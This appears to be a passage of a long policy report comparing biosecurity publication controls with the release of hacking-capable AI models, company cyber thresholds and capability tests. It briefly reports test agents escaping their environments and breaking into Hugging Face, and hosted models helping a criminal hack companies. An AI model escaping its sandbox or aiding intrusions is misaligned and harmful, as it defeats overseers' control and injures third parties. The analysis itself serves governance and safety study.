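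The policy gave agencies until mid-October 2026 to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance. Universities and other institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own committees. The 2025 suspensions stay in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. Meanwhile, NIH is rewriting the rules for the local biosafety committees that Fink's committee had wanted to build on. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH proposed extending the rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards.

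How decisions are made about finished papers has changed little since the editors addressed the issue in 2003. The policy suggests that journals consider stricter review for worrying manuscripts, and grants can carry conditions on how researchers share their results, but the policy gives no official a general power to stop publication. The government also concedes that it would need new legislation to stop dangerous research it does not fund.

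The ban exempts purely computational work unless it involves foreign countries or organisations of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House science office will instead convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

### Vetted access to sensitive data

One computational study showed that a journal could publish a dangerous finding and restrict the details. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch requests for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that this software often failed to recognise toxins and other proteins of concern after AI tools had redesigned them. The team worked with four DNA synthesis companies on patches that greatly improved detection.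 *Science* published the study in October 2025, about two years after Wittmann and his Microsoft colleague Eric Horvitz wrote a first technical report.

The paper left out the most sensitive data and code, which are held by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Researchers who want access give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist with a relevant project. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms.

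Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the company gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme "in perpetuity". IBBIS can release material that is no longer sensitive, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. As far as Microsoft knows, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access of this kind before.

The NSABB wanted something close to this for the bird flu papers but could not get it. Unlike the officials of 2012, Wittmann's team had a custodian and funding in place before the paper appeared. The team was also under less pressure, because the companies that most needed the findings had helped write the patches.

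The arrangement's effect on safety is harder to judge. The team used open-source design tools, so a capable group could probably produce similar data without applying for access. The team also had not made the redesigned proteins in a laboratory. A follow-up, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, noted that the severity of the weakness therefore remained unclear. The scheme withholds a ready-made collection and the code behind it, which should slow less skilled people more than experts.

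Others want to vet the users of biological AI tools as well as the readers of sensitive data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on a tool's risk. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know your scientist*, would have universities and other research institutions vouch for their scientists, much as banks have to know their customers. They argue that filtering a tool's outputs is not enough, because nobody can yet reliably predict a protein's function from its design. Under their plan, access would be easy for a scientist at a large university but probably rather hard for a competent one who works alone or in a country whose institutions the tool's owner does not know.

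## How far the comparison between biology and hacking holds

Biosecurity boards and AI developers face a similar choice. Each has something that would help both attackers and defenders, and can publish it, withhold it or share it with a few people. But releasing a hacking model is very different from releasing a virology paper, and software can be patched in a way that human bodies cannot. Only some lessons from the bird flu dispute therefore apply to AI models.

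### A fact, a service and a file

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the kind of danger that the NSABB was dealing with. He defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes several kinds. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, knowing that a nuclear bomb is possible helps someone who wants to build one. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public, which helps an attacker choose among many options.

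The NSABB's November 2011 plan would have reduced the data hazard but not the idea hazard, because Fouchier had already told a conference that he had made the virus. Anthropic likewise revealed the idea in its April 2026 announcement but kept the details of unpatched flaws secret.

A model that can hack is more than information. Someone who reads a paper about a virus still has to do the experiments, whereas Anthropic's engineers asked Mythos Preview for an exploit and had one the next morning. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard leaves out words that do harm as commands, such as a dictator's order to invade, and his typology puts risks from computer systems, including AI, in a separate category. An exploit is a borderline case because it is text that a computer carries out. A model differs more from a paper because it can also write exploits for flaws that nobody knew about when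 the developer released it. The NSABB's members could read the bird flu manuscripts in two hours, but a developer has no comparable way to read a model and list the flaws it will find.

Publishing a paper is irreversible, but a developer can still restrict a hosted model after release. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that the developer can close gaps in the model's safeguards as people discover them. A mistaken release therefore does less harm, provided the developer notices the misuse in time. Open weights are as permanent as a paper, and misusing them takes much less skill because the model does much of an attacker's work.

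### Why software researchers publish flaws

Software security researchers normally publish the flaws they find. Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, let anyone discuss vulnerabilities that specialists had often kept to closed lists. Publishing the details of a flaw became known as full disclosure. Critics said that it armed hackers and that overworked administrators could not keep up. Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, replied that attackers often had an exploit months or years before the software's maker heard of the flaw, and that an administrator who knew about it could at least take precautions. He also said that open discussion taught programmers to avoid whole classes of mistakes, though he admitted that it put dangerous code into some irresponsible hands.

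The security specialist Bruce Schneier added an economic argument in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). A software flaw hurts users much more than the company that sells the software, so companies had little reason to pay for repairs. They ignored private reports, and when researchers announced a flaw without details, they called it theoretical. According to Schneier, companies started fixing flaws only when researchers published the full details. Companies and some researchers then agreed on a compromise, "responsible disclosure", in which the researcher tells the company first and the public later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities, popularised a limit of 90 days between the two. Schneier thought the compromise worked only while companies expected publication to follow.

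Schneier's argument that publishing software flaws shames companies into fixing them fails for biological viruses, because no company is responsible for fixing people's vulnerability to infection. Publishing a frightening paper may persuade a government to pay for a vaccine, but the vaccine will usually take years.

AI is making it harder to keep software flaws secret, even for 90 days. In April 2026, the researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks (The Decoder, *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*). Kaufman (2026), in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, favours very short periods of secrecy and describes a Linux flaw that a second researcher reported nine hours after the first. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, told its developers that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition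 not secret" (Tom's Hardware), and the project now treats them as public.

Researchers are moving towards faster publication of flaws, while developers hold back the models that find them. These practices conflict less than they seem to, because a report of one flaw helps one maintainer fix it, whereas the public release of a model that can find thousands of flaws gives attackers and maintainers the same search tool on the same day, with no private warning for maintainers. A developer that wants to give maintainers the kind of warning they get under responsible disclosure has to let them use the model before releasing it publicly.

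### Shevlane and Dafoe's account

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, try to explain why such different habits can each make sense. They ask whether publishing a piece of research will, on balance, increase or reduce the harm from misuse. They look at the following factors:

- **Possession without publication.** Attackers might discover the knowledge themselves or get it from each other, in which case publication adds little to the danger. Defenders might also have it already, in which case it adds little to their protection.
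- **Ability to use it.** A finding helps only people who can understand and apply it. Some findings contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a large investment.
- **Work on a solution.** Publication helps defence more if it brings in more people to look for a remedy.
- **Existence of a solution.** Some weaknesses need only a small change, but others are part of how the system works.
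- **Spread of the solution.** A website's owner can repair it for all users at once. Other remedies require millions of people to act.

The greater the possible harm, the larger the result in either direction. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the finding but not to discover it, a position Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone."

Software flaws do well on these factors. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many machines install it automatically. Attackers may also find the flaw on their own. Viruses do worse because some, such as HIV, have no vaccine. Designs for enriching uranium do worst because they help a country build a bomb but not a shelter from one.

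Shevlane and Dafoe's best example is a dispute about locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He followed his field's customs, but locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and change locks by hand all over the world. If the factors are right, the locksmiths' criticism was reasonable, even though the same researcher would have been right to publish a flaw in a web browser.

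The account explains the norms in biology less well because it covers only effects on security, while much of the openness in biology has other reasons. A researcher quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) said that biological data is freely available because the field exists "for discovery and saving lives", and proposed restricting only the datasets most open to misuse. In software, a great many defenders need openness for the defence itself. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, nearly 150 security leaders objected that this weakened cyber defence, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The bird flu details had far fewer defensive users, mainly surveillance laboratories and vaccine researchers, so a restricted release would have deprived fewer defenders.

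Shevlane and Dafoe were pessimistic about publishing AI research because they expected misuse to exploit social habits that nobody can patch. Their example was criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone. This worry applies much less to models that attack software. On these factors, hacking should be one of the easier dangerous abilities to release, once maintainers have had time to use it.

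They also reject an excuse that might appeal to developers, that another team will soon publish the same thing. They argue that a researcher should ignore this and ask which decision the whole field ought to make. That is good advice for writing a common rule, but less helpful to a company acting alone.

### Skill, scale and frequency

A would-be bioterrorist needs a laboratory, materials and hands-on experience. The number of people who have all three is very uncertain. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports two experts' rough estimates of how many people in American universities could misuse a viral genome. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 and the other 40 to 70. They disagreed about how hard one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night.

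Hacking requires a computer and, increasingly, little skill. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a man who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. His own security was so poor that he edited his CV on a server he was using for attacks. He gave the models vague instructions and they filled in the rest. A model thus extends what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone down to people who could never have applied a research paper. Both models were hosted, so their developers could cut him off, but that power was of limited use because the models flagged only ten requests in total across more than 1,000 sessions.

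The worst case is much larger in biology than in hacking. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) estimates that a biological attack could kill millions, and considers cyberattacks much less likely to kill people. He also thinks defence has a better chance of keeping up in software. A pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment. Some malicious programs also spread by themselves, but software fixes can be distributed automatically too. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cautions that warnings like Amodei's rest on limited evidence, since no AI-enabled biological attack has happened. The worst cyberattacks could still be serious. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* names power grids, financial networks and hospital systems among the things at risk.

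Attacks on computers happen all the time, while Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. A developer that misjudges a model's hacking ability may therefore discover the mistake within weeks, while the NSABB could not expect to learn of its mistakes so quickly. But frequent thefts of company data are weak evidence about the chance of a long blackout, so for the rarest and worst cyberattacks, a developer has almost as little evidence as the NSABB had.

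### A machine without a patch, a disease with a vaccine

Suppose a model finds a flaw in the controller of an old pump at a waterworks, and the manufacturer has closed. An attacker can use the flaw, but nobody will write a patch, and full disclosure can't pressure the manufacturer into writing one. Each operator has to replace the controller or cut it off from outside networks by hand, so the controller is more like the master-keyed lock than like a browser.

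Such equipment is common enough to matter. Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) presents an article by Melissa Hathaway that describes unsupported legacy systems as a growing risk. A reader who said he had designed medical and telecoms equipment blamed regulatory approval, saying that the wait for a test laboratory alone could last up to a year.

A hopeful result about software also does not apply to these machines. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) found that, in simple mathematical models, growing investment on both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. One explanation is that defenders who search hard enough will already have patched most of the flaws an attacker finds. At the waterworks, defenders can find a flaw and still be unable to remove it, so warning operators privately makes more sense than publishing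 the flaw.

The argument for publishing a paper about a dangerous pathogen is stronger if a government has an effective vaccine in stock. The California team reasoned this way in 2013 when it withheld a toxin's sequence until there was a treatment. But a stockpiled vaccine is like a patch that nobody has installed, because health workers still have to get it to people faster than the disease spreads, and there may not be enough doses. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (Turner, 2025) summarises a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to make, while vaccines and stockpiles cost billions and need continual funding. If the paper also showed how to get around the vaccine, the stockpile would not be a reason to publish it.

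How quickly a remedy can reach the last exposed person or machine therefore matters more than whether the danger is biological or digital. The pump may stay exposed for longer than a vaccinated population, although an outbreak could kill many more people. An essay on the blog The Course Correct defines the balance between attack and defence as the ratio of the cost of an attack to the cost of preventing it. It argues that a technology has no single balance, because the ratio changes with the attacker, the aim and the target. The same model could therefore make a bank safer and a waterworks less safe.

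### Whether the analogy misleads policy

One objection to all such comparisons is that people apply one field's conclusions to another without checking whether the same reasons hold. With GPT-2, for example, Aaron Gokaslan, one of two students who replicated the model, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, and criticised OpenAI for waiting several months. But a software company uses that month to write a patch, and no patch could stop readers from believing fake text.

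An official who thinks of a hacking model as a kind of virus may want to keep it from nearly everyone, including the software maintainers who need it. The official may also watch for a single catastrophe and overlook a steady rise in break-ins. Corn makes this second point in *What can cybersecurity learn from biosecurity?*. Biosecurity norms assume separate, visible events, and he wants norms for cyberspace that also cover continuous and ambiguous activity.

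One argument for the comparison is that decision-makers will use some precedent anyway, and are safer if they compare it openly. The people who argued about GPT-2 had already borrowed the language of software security, often without checking whether its assumptions held. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend looking at several fields. *Lessons from Cybersecurity for Biological AI Safety and Regulation* (2025) argues that lists of known threats will miss new pathogens, and that biosecurity should learn from computer defences designed on the assumption that attackers will get in.

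The reply is convincing for lessons about procedure. A body reviewing AI models could run into the same problems the NSABB had with restricted sharing, secret evidence and conflicts of interest, because these had little to do with viruses. The reply is much weaker on how long to wait and whether to publish by default, because both depend on how fast people can repair the damage.

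## How company policies define a cyber threshold

Once a model is finished, its developer has a strong commercial reason to decide that it is safe enough to sell. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have therefore published policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability fixed in advance. When a model reaches one, the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop the release. OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking and Google DeepMind has one. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the May 2026 version of its policy had no threshold for hacking.

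### The thresholds and their consequences

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real attacks. OpenAI then has to secure the model against theft, and may not release it without safeguards against misuse. The company also needs safeguards against the model doing harm on its own initiative before its staff use the model on a large scale.

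A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

1. Without human help, it can discover zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them.
2. Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

A hardened system is one whose owners have taken extra steps to protect it. At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well as before release, even if it never plans to release the model, partly because such a model could break into OpenAI's own systems. Until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, it must "halt further development".

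OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the company's duties under a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sorts cyber capability into three tiers. Tier 2 is close to the High threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and Tier 3 repeats the two Critical conditions almost word for word, so the *Frontier Governance Framework* adds hardly any cyber test of its own. It does cover much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

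Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, which the first version of its policy defined as levels of ability at which a model may pose severe risks. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, includes cyber among the levels for misuse, along with weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. Before general release, the company must make a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve the safety case, according to a summary by ConductAtlas.

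Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, had thresholds for four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, AI that automates research, and AI in a position to commit serious sabotage. It had no threshold for criminals using a model to hack. Anthropic (2026) recorded no such addition in its notes on the next three versions, which ended with version 3.3 on 26 May.

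### Anthropic's policy and Mythos Preview

In the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical report published with the announcement, Anthropic said that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from the policy's requirements. Five days earlier, in version 3.1 of the policy, it had clarified that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, even where the policy did not require a pause. It said this had already been true under version 3.0.

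Readers of the system card disagreed about what this meant. Some critics concluded that Anthropic had weakened the policy so far that it could no longer block any release. A more charitable reader replied that the model had passed the policy's checks and that Anthropic had held it back because of a specific danger those checks didn't cover. The charitable reading fits what Anthropic did in April, but it offers little reassurance about later models. If no rule required Anthropic to withhold this model, it could release the next hacking model without violating its policy.

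A narrower dispute concerns deadlines. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its risk assessment when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. It also required one within 30 days of a finding that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic started using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect, and many launch partners had it for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic published the discussion on 7 April.

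The essay *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that giving launch partners access probably counted as public deployment, which would make the discussion late. The policy didn't define "public deployment", so outsiders can't tell from the text whether that access counted. The author was undecided about whether Anthropic had also missed a separate 30-day deadline, because the policy set no date for making the finding that starts the 30 days. The author thought the lapse mattered little in itself, but considered it a bad sign if Anthropic could not follow its own checklist.

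### How the policies differ

OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do. The thresholds exist because of the harm a model might cause, but the tests do not measure that harm. This makes testing easier, since harm also depends on who uses the model and how fast others patch their software. Anthropic assesses risk more directly. Since version 3.0 of its policy, it has published regular reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models. Google DeepMind considers both capability and risk, defining a critical level as an ability that could bring severe risk.

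The policies also differ in how much they specify about the attacker. OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers help for novices (people with basic technical training), and its Critical threshold covers help for experts. Its cyber thresholds don't specify an attacker and depend instead on how much the model does by itself, which makes sense if anyone can give it a goal and leave it to work. But the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. Both of OpenAI's examples of High ability involve automation, so a model that greatly helps experts could be dangerous without meeting either one. The governance document comes closer to specifying an attacker, since Tier 2 refers to substantial help for "small organizations".

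OpenAI tests whether a model meets a threshold by using a version that rarely refuses, together with the best available tools, and considers safeguards afterwards. "Critical" therefore describes the model without safeguards, so OpenAI did not contradict itself by releasing Astra two days after declaring it Critical. Google DeepMind's safety case also considers safeguards in a second step. Anthropic's published judgements often assess capability and safeguards together. In the Mythos Preview system card, for example, it wrote that its safeguards made the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible".

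At all three companies the final decision is internal. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he designates appoints the panel and makes the decision, and can decide without the panel. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls that company's new section on governance thin and its external accountability limited. Anthropic went somewhat further in April 2026, when it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers, though these reviews do not give outsiders a veto.

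### "Cannot rule out" and "has shown"

A threshold needs a rule for cases where it is unclear whether a model has reached it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and assessments by experts. Although OpenAI had not shown that Astra met either condition for Critical, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and began monitoring all work in which Astra acted as an agent. It also paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

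OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra did meet the threshold, partly because it had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working exploits from them. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before tightening its controls, Astra would have spent more than three weeks under the weaker ones.

The two standards differ in who has to produce the evidence. If a company must act as soon as it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, whoever wants fewer safeguards has to show that the safeguards are unnecessary. If it must act only when tests have shown the ability, the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict the model. The first standard will sometimes restrict a harmless model, and the second will sometimes allow a dangerous one to be released. In 2012 the NSABB put the burden on the people who wanted to withhold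 a paper, which is closer to the second standard.

The cautious standard makes technical sense because a low score might only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

But the cautious standard becomes harder to apply as models improve. OpenAI explains in its governance document that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not establish that it has. A model that fails an easy hacking exercise is unlikely to manage a difficult real attack, while one that passes may or may not be able to. Once models pass all the easy exercises, the company loses its easiest way to rule out the threshold. Anthropic had this problem in February 2026 with a threshold for automated AI research. It determined that Claude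 Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. A developer in that position may end up treating every new model as over the threshold, which would then no longer distinguish between models.

OpenAI says it has acted "out of an abundance of caution" in the past, but it has not made this caution a binding rule. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It could therefore require stronger evidence next time without changing the policy.

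Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution". Constantin (2026) quoted him in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* but pointed out that OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in the previous three weeks. In one escape, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the escapes were a good reason to doubt the old controls regardless of Astra's test results.

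Confusion between preparing for a threshold and reaching it has also led to wrong dates. OpenAI says that in February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Some accounts put this in 2025, probably because of reports such as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was planning "as though each new model could reach" High, but it had not yet assigned a model to that level.

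### Fixed thresholds or a fresh judgement each time

The main argument for a fixed threshold is that a company writes it before it has a finished model to sell. A fixed threshold also lets the company prepare. OpenAI (2023) explained in the first version of its framework that measures such as stronger security take time to build, so it needed to forecast when it would need them. A written threshold also lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. Critics could hold Anthropic to its publication deadlines because those were in writing, but they had no written commitment to cite when challenging its decision to give a hacking model to some 50 organisations.

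The argument for judging each model afresh is that nobody can list every danger in advance. Anthropic's list left out hacking, but the company still recognised the danger in Mythos Preview. The US government dropped its list of pathogens in July 2026 for much the same reason. Fixed thresholds also go out of date. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger is that nobody could have caused it with the tools available around 2021. Attackers in late 2026 have far better tools, and a new model may add little to them.

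Applying a threshold still requires judgement, because "many" systems is not a specific number and experts can disagree about what makes a target "reasonably hardened". The critique of OpenAI's 2025 rewrite described the High threshold as vague and Critical as sounding extremely high, but Astra reached Critical within a year and a half.

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 is decent evidence that judgement can lead to caution, but much weaker evidence that it will when a rival has just released something similar. A threshold is therefore most useful as a minimum that the company's judgement can add to but not reduce. Anthropic has such minimums for the four dangers its policy lists, but for hacking it had only its judgement. Version 3.1 of the policy made clear that the company may go beyond the minimums.

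### Whether companies rewrite thresholds when they reach them

Critics often accuse companies of rewriting a threshold as soon as a model gets near it. Comparing the two published versions of OpenAI's policy is a fairly direct way to check this.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model can demonstrate high-value exploits against hardened targets unaided, or carry out such attacks from a detailed strategy | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
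| Critical | Zero-day exploits across all software projects, or new attack strategies from a broad goal | Zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or new attack strategies from a broad goal |
| Release | Only if the risk with safeguards is Medium or lower | At High, only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
| Development | Only if the risk with safeguards is High or lower | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

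The 2025 wording made both levels easier to reach, so the charge is wrong about the definitions. Under the 2023 text, OpenAI would have had to rely on the second Critical condition alone, because nobody could have shown that Astra was able to break "all software projects".

The charge is stronger on the consequences of reaching a threshold. In 2023 OpenAI planned to retest a model with safeguards in place and release it only if the result fell to Medium. In 2025 it called this method flawed and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard. The new method may well be better, since a model that refuses a test question can still have the ability being tested. But the new standard, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, has no pass mark, and according to the critique of the rewrite, it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI also allowed itself to lower its safeguards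 if another developer released an equally capable model without comparable ones. It may do so only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its own safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI made these changes when it thought High cybersecurity capability was close, ten months before it first treated a model as having it.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but the rewrite came too late. On 18 August 2026, after the warning about Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. No new version appears to have come out before 3 September, when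 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release.

It is also doubtful whether OpenAI followed its stopping rule. It paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. But the two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, and smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. Whether this was enough depends on when OpenAI had "specified" safeguards for Critical. On 1 September it said that safeguards must stop malicious users from carrying out the attacks in the Critical definition, and must detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes many measures for both requirements, which supports the view that OpenAI honoured the purpose of the rule. But the framework still lacked the general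 standard that the rule seems to call for, one that OpenAI could also apply to the next model.

An example from Anthropic's history fits the charge better, though it doesn't concern hacking. Two weeks after the company conceded that it was struggling to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold. The new text was not simply more lenient, since Anthropic believed that several of its past models would meet the related threshold for sabotage. In a smaller case from 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. The company's reason, that rushing makes tests worse, is plausible, but it would have been more credible if Anthropic had met the deadline.

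Google DeepMind published four versions of its policy between May 2024 and April 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) said one revision sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. According to an outside analysis, version 3.1 was an improvement overall, mainly because it added a new kind of capability level and a higher security standard.

The next version of OpenAI's framework will be a harder test of the charge than any of these, because the company will write it while selling a model rated Critical, the highest level. Unless OpenAI adds a higher one, a model far better at hacking than Astra will fall into the same category, and no threshold will require the company to do more.

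## Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold

Developers test whether a model has reached a cyber threshold by having it attack targets ranging from purpose-built puzzles to widely used browsers, and counting how often it succeeds. Puzzles are easy to run and score, but real attacks are longer and messier. Trials on real software come closer to what the thresholds describe, but they take days of experts' time and cover only a few targets.

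### Four kinds of test

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model has to break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has puzzles at several levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each puzzle tests only one skill, while an attack on a company can require dozens of steps across many machines.

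Exploit benchmarks give the model a description of a vulnerability that is already public and require it to write a working exploit. ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and gives partial credit. ExploitGym uses almost 900, drawn from programs including V8 and the core of the Linux operating system, and gives credit only for complete success. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, ExploitBench is the harder of the two because it leaves more of the software's defences on and gives the model less information.

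Neither benchmark measures whether a model can find a vulnerability on its own. Discovery is also hard to grade. When OpenAI used a discovery benchmark called SEC-bench Pro, it found that the automatic grader could not reliably determine whether a model had identified the intended flaw, so it added a second AI agent to check.

Evaluators can use a simulated company network to test whether a model can sustain a long attack. AISI's exercise, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and ends with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. But nobody defends the network, it lacks security tools that companies often have, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended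 ones.

The test that most closely matches a threshold like OpenAI's Critical is an expert trial, in which testers have the model attack current, hardened software with no planted flaw. If the model builds a working exploit, the realism of the target isn't in dispute. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with another week or a different target. Testers can run only a few such trials, which can show that an attack is possible but not how often it would work. They also have to keep the details secret until maintainers have patched the software, so other experts can't repeat the trial before then.

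### Mythos Preview and its predecessor

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was already on the market and was the obvious model to compare it with. In The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack exercise, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It failed AISI's second exercise, Cooling Tower, which is built around industrial control systems. It got stuck among the network's ordinary computers, so AISI drew no conclusion about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

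In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anthropic's partners had been using this version since 7 April, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. AISI's first results therefore understated the capabilities of the model that Anthropic had given its partners. Some people who argued that Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also relied on scores from the earlier version.

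Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. In curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries in the world, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the tools the project had used before.

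Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. For discovery, it relied mainly on counts of reported vulnerabilities. In May, 21 notable organisations reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's project also provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

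This uncertainty only slightly weakens the case for Anthropic's decision. The company had named exploit building as one of the main reasons for the limited release, and the evidence of a jump is strongest for that skill.

### Astra and the Critical rating

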